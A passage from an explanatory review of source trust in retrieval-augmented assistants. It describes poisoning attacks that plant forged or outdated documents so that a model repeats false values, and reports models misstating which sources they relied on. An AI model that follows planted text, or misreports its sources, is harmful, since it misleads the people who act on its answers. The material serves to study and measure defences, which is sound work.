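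These results only partly favour strict curation. If the service had discarded every web answer with a flagged source, roughly 60% of the web answers would have remained and addressed the question, a higher share than the approved articles achieved. But among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from approved articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. The approved collection's main weakness was its coverage, partly because of its age. Adding current articles might recover many of the missing answers without opening the system to every website.

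Einarsson and colleagues also tested a softer preference by running web search with and without a list of trusted sites in the prompt. The list raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. Unlisted sites aren't necessarily bad, but asking the model to prefer certain sources gave the service little control over what it cited.

### An approved list for building regulations

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a much stronger preference for approved documents on an assistant for UK building regulations. The assistant used LightRAG, which retrieves passages and also builds a graph of the entities and relations in the documents. A manifest listed the approved documents with their hashes. Passages from listed documents received a trust score of 2, and planted passages received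 −1. These scores kept all the planted passages out of the prompt.

When an attack planted five passages per question, the undefended assistant answered 42% of the targeted questions correctly. With the manifest-based ranking, it answered 86% correctly and refused none.

The thesis then measured how the ranking affected accuracy when there was no attack. Accuracy didn't change on LightRAG's local search path, which starts from entities, but fell by 32 points on the global path, which starts from relations and themes. Every passage in the clean collection came from a listed document and so had the same trust score, which means the manifest can't have caused the loss. The formula also penalises passages that rank highly on one search path but are missing from the others, and switching to the global path changed which genuine passages were penalised.

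For the same reason, the unchanged accuracy on the local path doesn't show that a manifest has no drawbacks. No question depended on an unlisted document. To test that case, He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the regulations and wrote 20 questions that depended on it.

| Amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Absent | 3 |
| In the collection but not on the manifest | 17 |
| In the collection and on the manifest | 16 |

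Leaving a needed document off the manifest appeared to do no harm, but only because its content still reached the model. The ranking removed the amendment's passages, but LightRAG's graph descriptions repeated their wording in 14 of the 16 questions where this could be traced in the thesis. Planted claims also reached the model through these descriptions in the two cases examined. Without this leak, the assistant would probably have done little better with an unlisted amendment than with none.

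### A cap on untrusted places

Karunanidhi proposes capping the number of untrusted documents in the retrieved results. With 15 places and a cap of two, for example, the system would include at most two untrusted documents and fill the other places with trusted ones. An attacker couldn't get a third document in by matching the question more closely, but a useful untrusted document could still get in. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this.

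The cap would have to be low. In the Aegis test, planted rounds filled only three of the 15 places even without a defence, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. When Mohanty and colleagues tested their layered defence, 13% of attacks succeeded when one of five passages was poisoned, and 42% when two were. The right cap probably also differs between collections, because the share of poison that the defence could tolerate ranged from 21% to 56% across the three they tested.

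Even a cap of one leaves some risk. In the building regulations test, one planted passage per question replaced the correct value with the attacker's in 16% of answers for one half of the questions and 11% for the other half. That passage took up a small part of the prompt, which had room for 20. In the refund case, the colleague in sales planted only one file, which any cap above zero would allow.

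A cap also leaves open which untrusted documents to include. If the system chooses those most similar to the question, text written to match it will rank above genuine untrusted evidence. An attacker who plants at least as many documents as the cap allows could then exclude all of that evidence, although Karunanidhi argues that a cap can't reduce genuine evidence to zero.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits how long unapproved documents stay searchable, instead of limiting their places in the results. A new document is searchable at once but is hidden if a check hasn't approved it by a deadline. When the checks fell behind, the deadline cut the median number of times that searches returned planted documents from 34 to 7. The deadline could also hide clean documents until their checks finished.

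Checks took seconds in these tests, but a policy team might need weeks to review a file. A short deadline would then hide most of the company's unreviewed files, and with a long one the forgery could do harm for weeks.

### From agent memory to company documents

The margin formula applies to any search that adds a trust score to similarity, including document search, but the measured values are less likely to carry over. In a chat history, the answer is often a passing remark in a conversation about something else, so a planted round that repeats the question scores much higher on similarity. An official policy page is already about the subject of the question, so a forged page should have a smaller advantage over it. If the colleague in sales only changes 30 to 180 in a copy of the current policy, the two texts will be almost equally similar to the question, and even the default weight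 in Aegis would put the current policy first.

Ranking the original above the altered copy may not be enough, though. If the assistant retrieves ten passages, the model may still read the copy in second place, as it read the planted rounds under the default weight. To keep the copy out, the penalty must be large enough for ten trusted passages to outscore it. A large company archive will usually contain that many, even if most have little to do with refunds. For the same reason, useful untrusted documents would probably drop out of the results from a large archive at least as completely as they did with a memory of 250 chat rounds.

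Some company questions depend on untrusted sources. For example, the earliest report of a product fault may be in a support ticket. A single penalty for everything in the sales folder would be too weak for refund questions or too strong for questions about client orders, so the case for setting rules by subject also applies to ranking.

These rankings all assume that the trust labels are right, but laundering can make them wrong. Even with correct labels, scoring by source would raise or lower the current policy, the superseded policy and the rejected draft together, because they share a source.

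## Do models notice when a document no longer applies?

Someone or something has to recognise that the 60-day refund policy lapsed in March. People who favour status records want ordinary software to do this before the model reads anything. Others would let the model weigh the documents, and expect it to use dates and context as an employee would. If they are right, a company could print a date beside each passage and would not need to record which document replaced which.

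The most direct test comes from Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance was reversed (87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy). One example they cite is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each case has a question, a current answer supported by a short document, and a superseded answer supported by another that is outdated rather than poisoned, despite the paper's title.

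### Correct answers that an outdated document overturned

A model that gives an old answer after reading an old document may never have known the new one. To exclude such cases, Ahmed and colleagues first asked every question without documents and kept the set $E_m$ that model $m$ answered correctly. The poisoning rate is the share of that set that the model then gets wrong:

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^*\right]$$

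Here $q_i$ is the question, $d_i$ the outdated document, $\hat{y}_m$ the model's answer and $y_i^*$ the current answer. The bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on its own, but gets three of those eight wrong after reading the outdated documents. The rate is 3/8, or 37.5%, because the two questions it got wrong on its own are excluded.

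The researchers varied the prompt on about 50 medical questions per model. One heading gave only the document's year, and the other also called it the "most current" documentation. Some prompts added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 34% | 61% |
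| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

A model that repeats the old answer in the last two rows is arguably following its instructions, so the first row is a better guide to its own judgement. But the higher figures may be closer to what a company would see, because document assistants usually get an instruction to answer from the passages.

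With the strongest prompt, rates across four open models ranged from 17% to 91%. Llama 3.1 70B had both the lowest rate (on software) and the highest (on medicine), and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. GPT-5.5, a much newer OpenAI model, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the subject. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the samples outside medicine are small.

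Ahmed and colleagues also gave six open models the current medical documents and told the models to follow them. Each model then gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, and the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without the documents. This shows that added text doesn't always confuse the models, but not that they can tell good guidance from bad, since a model that copied every document would score just as well.

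The smaller models were poor at judging whether documents were outdated, even when asked directly. Llama 3.1 8B classed all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B called most of the outdated ones "uncertain". As with misinformation, doubting a document often didn't stop a model from using it. Of 53 questions where Llama had separately classed the old advice as superseded, it still got 35 wrong when told to follow the document.

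### The same document on two dates

In a second experiment, the researchers isolated temporal applicability, which is whether a document's content applies on the date the question concerns. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule ended. Each model saw the same old document, question and pair of possible answers twice, with only the evaluation date changed. The model should choose the old answer when the date is before the rule ended and the new answer when it is after.

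If $R_m(1)$ is the share of old answers while the document is valid, and $R_m(0)$ the share after it has lapsed, the applicability gap is

$$G_m=R_m(1)-R_m(0).$$

For example, a model might give the old answer 45 times out of 50 while the document is valid and 39 times out of 50 once it no longer applies. Its gap is 0.90 − 0.78, or 0.12. A perfect model has a gap of 1, while a model that always follows or always ignores the document has a gap of 0.

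| Model | Dates only | End of validity given in a sentence | End of validity given in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When it also gave the date a document stopped being valid, they switched in 47 to 50.

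Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can apply a validity rule but don't reliably infer it from dates. That is a little harsh, because dates alone don't show whether a document still applies. A person who had never heard of the replacement couldn't tell whether a 2023 policy still applied in 2026 either. A model can pass the dates-only test only if its training covered the change. Training can't cover a change to a private refund policy, so a company still can't rely on dates for that kind of document. Printing "June 2023" beside the 60-day page would probably do little, while "in force until 1 March 2026" would probably work with a large model.

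In the two large models, the researchers then copied the internal state at the evaluation date from the prompt where the rule was valid into the prompt where it had lapsed. This moved the model's preference between the two answers about as far as changing the date itself did. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect. The first result is close to guaranteed, because they made the swap at the first layer, where the state holds little more than the text of the date. More interestingly, some of the components carrying the effect also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number passes a threshold. A model that is given an end date may therefore just be comparing two dates, which ordinary software can do.

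### Ranking newer documents higher

A search step could also favour recent documents, so that the model is less likely to read an outdated one. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the top four search results for a question $q$. Each document's score is the average of its relevance and its recency, plus a small bonus:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{\cos(d,q)+r(d)}{2}+\frac{b(d)}{10}.$$

The recency term $r$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and $b$ is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about supersession and 0 otherwise. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each reversal.

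With correct dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. The largest drop was from 64% to 54%, so most of the poisoning remained. With no dates, the change ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.1-point rise. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, which made it worse than ordinary search.

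The scaling may partly explain the modest gains. In an archive covering thirty years, the 2026 refund policy would score only $0.5\times 3/30$, or 0.05, more for recency than the 2023 version. A cosine similarity 0.10 higher for the old page would offset that difference. Recency is also a poor substitute for validity, since the altered copy could be as new as the current policy, and the older page is the one that applies to a February purchase.

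### Longer documents and newer models

Most of these figures come from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. The document in the poisoning test was very short, little more than a year and a recommended action, and the model wasn't given the current version alongside it. The free-text answers were classified by an automatic judge, which matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 sampled answers but on only 84% of those about platform policy. Errors of that size could shift a rate by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 30% to 66%. The two-date experiment didn't need a judge because the models chose between fixed answers.

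*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with full-length documents in seven newer models, all from the Gemini family, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers wrote 630 patient scenarios about guidance that BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Without documents, the models followed the current guidance 70.9% of the time on average. Giving them the revised article raised this average by 15.0 points, while giving them the superseded article left every model well below its score without documents.

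These scores include questions the models got wrong anyway, so they aren't poisoning rates. Bergamaschi and colleagues also point out that following supplied guidance is useful because it lets a hospital steer a model towards local practice. In a related test, giving the models the US edition for an international case, or the reverse, sharply lowered their scores. Both editions were current, so a correct end date wouldn't have helped. A multinational company would have the same problem if its refund terms differed between countries.

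### Current and outdated versions side by side

A real search may return the old policy and its replacement together. The replacement then gives the model evidence that the policy changed, which the date on the old page alone can't do.

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), models read two versions of a Wikipedia page and answered a question about a day when the newer version applied. Each version showed its revision date and its collection date. The collection date is the day someone downloaded the version, so it should not affect the answer. Swapping the two collection dates, which were one day apart, lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points. Telling the models to ignore collection dates didn't solve the problem. When Qwen3.5 could reason before answering, its accuracy loss fell from 30.1 points to 11.1, but another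 reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 51.8 points.

The swap changed the scores of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. On 128 invented records, which no model could know from training, both gave the current answer every time at high effort. This is the best evidence that a model can pick the right version of a document without a record of which replaced which, as long as it is given both versions with accurate revision dates. A company using a weaker model should keep import dates out of the prompt, since importing the whole archive again would give the 60-day page a new import date.

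Some models also did well on a change that affected thousands of facts at once. In July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) gave models passages from before and after the reform and asked about the current arrangement. Small models with no prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had it. The five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not explain the gap. If it does, company documents are harder, because the model will have no prior knowledge of the change.

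Models that knew about a change didn't always apply it either. Without any documents, 14 of the 20 models that knew of the reform gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%, and for most models the date worked better in the question than in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The refund assistant should therefore put the purchase date in the question.

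Two versions of the same page are an easy test, though, because the model only has to choose the newer one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all the misleading documents in two existing benchmarks were older than the correct ones. Web searches also return newer pages that answer a slightly different question. For example, if a model is asked who has won the most Album of the Year awards, a 2026 page about the artist with the most wins can mislead it, because the record holder is a sound engineer. Hu and colleagues traced the errors of search-equipped models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the main cause was conflicting evidence, even when the search had found everything the model needed. A new page about refunds on gift cards could mislead the refund assistant in the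 same way.

The newest version of a document can also be the wrong one. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on German law, including cases governed by an older version of a statute. In one case, a police officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge in March 2017, five months before a new law allowed it. Models with web search tended to apply the newer law. Two systems did much better by extracting the date of the events and retrieving only the provisions in force on that date. Prior and colleagues conclude that validity at the time of the events should be a hard constraint.

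All these comparisons depend on the search finding both versions, but it can miss the replacement, as it did with the lodash fix in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*.

### When the prompt contradicts the documents

Even when a document states when it applies, a model may not use that information. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, whose amendments state what they replace and when they take effect. Given the relevant documents, the best of nine models found the value in force on a particular date 75.3% of the time. On 116 questions, the prompt also contained a confident statement of the wrong version, and no model scored above 27.6% on those, even with the official text present.

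This result looks far worse than the 47 to 50 correct switches out of 50, but the tasks differ. The customs documents mix two languages and two calendars, some run to over a hundred pages, and an answer with a wrong date could receive no credit. Still, the false statement seems to cause much of the poor performance. A refund assistant would face the same difficulty whenever an employee asked, "Since we have 60 days, can this customer still return the jacket?"

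### When the record has a gap

The false statement can come from the status record itself. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), four models checked answers that cited technical standards for the internet, and had to notice when a newer standard had replaced the cited one. With a correct record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The models could still read the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards.

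| Model | Caught with both texts and no record | Caught with a record reading "in force" | Caught with the same record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. The warning worked for three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, compared with none when it read the record alone.

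The sample is small, and the models were reviewing finished answers rather than writing them. But the same thing could happen in the refund case if the policy team forgot to enter the March change. The record would show no end date for the 60-day policy, and a model that might otherwise have noticed the newer page could rely on the record instead.

A company could avoid this by running the two checks separately. Software would first exclude everything the record marks as replaced, and a model would then compare the remaining texts without seeing the record. Based on Shah and colleagues' counts, this combination would have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations with GPT-5.5, even with half of the record missing. It would also have raised those 8 false alarms, so someone on the policy team would have to review each page the model flagged before the assistant stopped using it.

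## How to measure source trust separately from access control

A company comparing two assistants can usually get a permission score for each, such as the share of questions on which forbidden text stayed out of the prompt. Scores for whether each assistant relied on the right documents are harder to find. None of the five views defines source trust in a way that a tester could apply to any assistant. The definition below takes authorship and standing from work on provenance, checks and dates from work on document status, and its treatment of reliance from research on attribution.

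### Two tests for each document

The access test is whether user $u$ may read document $d$. The trust test is whether the assistant should rely on $d$ for question $q$ at time $t$. A document passes the trust test only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its origin is authentic, meaning that the recorded author really supplied this text.
2. That author has standing on the subject of $q$.
3. The document passed its check, and nobody has withdrawn it since.
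4. It is valid at $t$ for $q$.

The result for each condition is fail, unknown or pass, in that order from lowest to highest. The document's overall result is the lowest of the four:

$$\text{Trust}(d,q,t)=\min\{\text{Origin}(d),\ \text{Standing}(d,q),\ \text{Check}(d),\ \text{Valid}(d,q,t)\}$$

The trust test does not depend on the user, and the access test does not depend on the question or the date, so neither result determines the other.

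Suppose the customer service employee asks about a jacket bought in April 2026. The company's records give these results.

| Document (invented) | Origin | Standing | Check | Valid in April 2026 | Trust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (30 days) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Superseded policy (60 days) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Altered copy (180 days) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unknown | Fail |
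| Rejected draft (80 days) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The altered copy passes on origin because the colleague in sales saved it under their own name. If it carried the policy team's name, it would fail on origin too. For a jacket bought in February, the superseded policy would pass and the current policy would fail.

Combining the two tests gives a two-by-two table.

| | Passes the trust test | Does not pass the trust test |
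|---|---|---|
| Employee may read it | Current policy | Superseded policy, altered copy, rejected draft |
| Employee may not read it | None | None |

Changing a document's permissions can change its row in this table but never its column. For example, if someone locked the policy folder, the current policy would move to the bottom row.

A document can pass the trust test and still be wrong, for example if the policy team types 30 when it meant 20. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that a correct signature can't establish whether the signed statement is true, because the same keys and signed text could exist whether the statement is true or false.

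The tester also has to judge validity from the whole store, because search can miss a document that changes the answer, such as the lodash fix in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*.

### Why "unknown" must not count as a pass

A result is unknown when a check never ran, a file has no reliable author, or nobody entered an end date. If unknown results counted as passes, the colleague would do best to leave every field blank, and an outage of the checking software would raise the company's trust score.

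The tester should report unknowns separately. Counting them as failures would make the score misleading, since it would treat thousands of genuine support tickets like forgeries. Leaving them out of an average without saying so is also risky. If ten documents are current and 90 have no dates, the average over the dated documents is 100%.

### From a bad document in the store to a bad answer

An answer is a trust failure if the user is allowed to read every document behind it but its deciding claim relies on a document that fails the trust test. The deciding claim is what the user will act on, in this case the number of days. If the assistant answers "30 days" and adds that a file from sales gives a different figure, it has mentioned the altered copy without relying on it. If the deciding claim relies on a document whose trust test result is unknown, the tester should count the answer as unverified.

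A bad document has to get through several stages before it does any harm, and testers should count it at each one:

- in the store
- among the search results
- in the prompt
- behind the answer's deciding claim

Different defences reduce the number of bad documents at different stages. An import check keeps them out of the store, trust-weighted ranking keeps them out of the top results, and a filter after the search keeps them out of the prompt. A bad document in the prompt counts as exposure, and whether exposure leads to reliance depends on how the model handles the text. The same defence can therefore look excellent or useless depending on which count a study reports.

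Logs can supply the first three counts if they are detailed enough. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a test design in which the environment records, for every retrieval, the document version it served and the access decision. The log should also cover summaries made from a document, such as the graph descriptions in He's test on building regulations.

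### Removing a document and asking again

Logs can't show whether a model relied on a document, because it may read the document and ignore it. Asking the model what it relied on doesn't work well either. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models said so in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also said it had used 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

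They measured the suggestion's real influence by removing it, and the same method works for documents. Suppose the assistant answers "180 days" with the altered copy in its prompt. The tester removes the copy and asks the question four more times. The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, because a new search would put another passage in the copy's place. If "180 days" comes back at most once, the answer depended on the copy. If it comes back three or four times, it didn't. If it comes back twice, the case stays unscored.

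Models also vary from run to run, which can look like an effect of the removal. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of their control questions when they gave it identical input twice. An assistant with both 30 and 180 in its prompt might waver more often. The tester can therefore repeat the question with the document present as well, and compare the two rates. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a counterfactual attribution score for claim $c$ in this way:

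$$\text{CAS}(d,c)=P(c\mid d\text{ present})-P(c\mid d\text{ removed})$$

If the assistant answers "180 days" in six of ten runs with the altered copy and in none without it, the score is 0.6.

Duplicates cause a bigger error. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on long reports in which the same fact appeared in more than one place. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived when the researchers hid the fact's official location but failed when they hid every copy they knew of. If a training slide repeats the 180-day figure, removing only the altered copy would leave the answer unchanged, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the altered copy had no influence.

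To avoid this, the tester can remove together all the documents that fail the trust test. If the deciding claim then changes, the answer is a trust failure. If the claim stays the same because a document that passes the test also supports it, the removed documents did no harm. This method doesn't identify which of several copies the model used, but a company doesn't need to know that if it only wants to count trust failures.

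An answer can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose the refund period was 30 days in 2019, later became 60, and is now 30 again. Search finds the 2019 page but misses the current one, so the assistant answers "30 days", and an accuracy test marks it correct. When the tester removes the old page, the assistant says it doesn't know, which shows that its answer depended on that page. This is a trust failure even though it harms no customer, and the assistant will probably keep answering "30 days" after the next change.

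### Replacing a value in the document

Removal works less well when the model may be able to answer without the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases in which the answer contained both values or neither.

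In six small and medium-sized models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims testable this way came from memory. The four larger models still attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, although the cited passages gave a different value after the edit.

To use this method on the altered copy, the tester could change 180 to 170 and see whether the answer follows. Three details from the study are useful here:

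- An early version of the test changed the passages but left the old value in their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.
- Implausible replacements sent models back to memory. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when a date moved by two to five years, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years.
- In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave the passage's value, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source.

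The tester should therefore edit every copy, including the titles, and choose a believable number. Memory should matter less for private facts such as a refund period.

### Why the usual scores miss trust failures

Faithfulness scores compare the answer with the retrieved text, so an answer that repeats the 180 days in the altered copy would count as faithful. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, points out that a lawyer also needs the retrieved text to match the law. It proposes testing whether a system can find the version of a provision that was valid on a given date.

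A support check also can't show where an answer came from. When Abbas and colleagues used one to separate answers based on memory from answers based on the passages, it did no better than chance on any of their six models.

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a document containing the claim. The link to the altered copy does. Chauhan proposes a stricter score for retracted papers:

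$$R_a=1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}$$

The denominator is at least 1 to avoid dividing by zero. Neutral discussion of a retraction doesn't lower the score. This score comes closer to measuring source trust, but it weights every citation equally. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.9 even if that paper is the only support for the claim that decides the answer.

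Leak tests check for text from documents the user may not read, so they miss the refund answer, which contains none. Attack success rate does count the 180-day answer, but it misses failures caused by stale pages and rejected drafts, because these involve no attack. Liu and colleagues found attack success or integrity scores in 61 of the 118 papers they surveyed, but a low attack success rate could mean anything from blocked instructions to failed theft of personal data.

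### AuditKIT's seven checks

The nearest thing to a ready-made tool is AuditKIT, an evaluation library that Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. It has seven checks that need no language model. They compare a record of what the assistant retrieved with a snapshot of the document store and a test case, which gives the date of the decision and the evidence needed to answer. The checks cover whether:

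- search found a complete set of the needed evidence
- that evidence was still in the final prompt
- the retrieved documents were current on the decision date
- the user had the right to see them
- the citations exist and support the answer
- the numbers are correct
- the assistant declined to answer exactly when it should have

AuditKIT scores access and freshness separately. When it lacks the information for a check, it returns "unknown", leaves that result out of the average and reports how many it left out. But none of the seven checks is designed to detect planted or rejected documents. A recent forgery that nobody has marked as superseded would presumably pass the freshness check, and so would the rejected draft. The freshness check also measures exposure, because it covers everything search returned, whether or not the answer relied on it.

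The paper's evaluation gives no evidence of how well these checks work, because none of its seven case studies uses them. The only retrieval study compares two search methods on six questions, using ordinary ranking and answer scores. Three of the checks appear in a code example about a lending limit, but every document in it is current and permitted, and every score is perfect.

### Trust-RAG Compass

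*Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Trust-RAG Compass, a framework with six dimensions: factuality, robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. The current version of its benchmark tests 19 models, with about 50 questions for each dimension.

Despite its name, the benchmark doesn't measure source trust. The factuality test comes closest. It replaces the retrieved documents with misleading ones, warns the model that they may contain errors, and counts how often the answer avoids the false claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 74%. Because the model isn't given an author, verification result or date for the documents, it has to judge them by its own knowledge or by oddities in the text. The accountability test scores citations, and the privacy test counts refusals to give out email addresses.

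The results show that citation accuracy has little to do with resisting bad documents. Qwen3.5 27B scored 92.5 out of 100 for its citations but avoided the false claim on only 4% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.2 for its citations and avoided the false claim on 30%. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone.

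### A test set with matched documents

A test of source trust needs good and bad documents that a permission check can't tell apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) provides part of this. Its synthetic store covers 60 company-policy topics, such as parental leave, with four successive versions of each. For 18 topics, it adds a newer but wrong message from Slack, a workplace chat service. The store has no rejected documents.

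A fuller test set could work as follows:

1. Testers choose 200 questions on separate subjects and write four documents for each: good, poisoned, stale and rejected. Each gives a different value.
2. The test user may read all four. The documents have similar lengths and layouts, and the poison comes in several styles, because filters can learn the quirks of one.
3. The testers add one relevant document per question that the user may not read, so that the permission check has something to block.
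4. Every document gets the records that the company would really keep, including the occasional missing date.
5. The assistant answers each question four times: with the good document alone, and with the good document plus each of the bad ones in turn.
6. For some questions, the testers also ask about an earlier date, when the stale document was correct. This catches a system that simply prefers the newest file.

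The run with only the good document gives a baseline for the assistant's performance and shows whether its defences remove evidence it needs. The *Fixed-Key* design likewise pairs every attack with a clean case and reports successful attacks and false rejections separately.

### Two assistants with the same permission score

The following results are invented. Assistant A checks permissions and ranks documents by relevance. Assistant B also excludes documents recorded as expired or as having failed a check, but it has no record of who has authority over each subject. The testers confirmed each trust failure by removing the bad document, and they scored every case.

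Each rate needs a confidence interval, and many studies leave it out. Liu and colleagues had serious concerns about the treatment of uncertainty in 72 of their 118 papers. The Wilson interval suits small counts. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a count of zero, the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, but 200 questions can't prove that a failure never happens. The Wilson interval for 0 of 200 runs from 0% to 1.9%.

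| Measure (200 questions each) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Access violations | 0, or 0% (0–1.9%) | 0, or 0% (0–1.9%) |
| Trust failures, poisoned document | 58, or 29.0% (23.2–35.6%) | 52, or 26.0% (20.4–32.5%) |
| Trust failures, stale document | 74, or 37.0% (30.6–43.9%) | 6, or 3.0% (1.4–6.4%) |
| Trust failures, rejected document | 46, or 23.0% (17.7–29.3%) | 2, or 1.0% (0.3–3.6%) |
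| Good document wrongly excluded | 0, or 0% (0–1.9%) | 18, or 9.0% (5.8–13.8%) |

The two assistants have identical permission scores, but Assistant A relied on the stale document about twelve times as often as Assistant B. Averaging over the three kinds of bad document would favour B by 10% to 30% and hide that B does almost nothing about forgeries.

The small difference on poisoned documents may be due to chance. Because both assistants answered the same questions, the testers can look at the questions that misled one assistant but not the other. Suppose only A was misled on 20 questions and only B on 14. If the two were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would happen about 39% of the time. The testers also shouldn't treat the 600 answers behind the average as independent, because many of them answer the same question. They can resample whole questions, as Ahmed and colleagues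 did when they estimated the accuracy of their automatic judge.

Counting at each stage shows that B did better on stale documents because its filter kept most of them out of the prompt. Suppose search found the stale document for 184 questions with either assistant. It reached A's prompt 160 times, and A relied on it 74 times, or 46%. It reached B's prompt only 8 times, because someone had forgotten to enter an end date, and B relied on it 6 times, or 75%. Eight cases are too few to conclude that B's model is more likely to rely on a stale document in its prompt, since the interval for 6 of 8 runs from 41% to 93%.

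The last row of the table is similar to a filter's false-positive rate, except that it counts questions instead of documents. The "utility retained" metric would combine this loss with the wrong answers in one figure. The testers could also divide the trust failures by the number of questions the assistant got right with the good document alone, to get something like Ahmed and colleagues' poisoning rate.

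These rates don't predict how often employees will get bad answers, because every test question had a bad document in the store. If only 5% of real questions have a stale document in the store, and we ignore the other two kinds of bad document, Assistant B would prevent a trust failure on about 1.7% of questions (5% of the 34-point difference) but lose the good document on 9%. If it gave no answer in those cases, and the company considered a wrong answer as bad as none, B would be worth using only if at least 26% of questions had a stale document. If the company considered a wrong answer five times as bad as none, about 5% would be enough.

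The company could also reduce the loss. If the 18 exclusions come from wrong dates on good pages, the policy team could use the test results to find and correct those pages.
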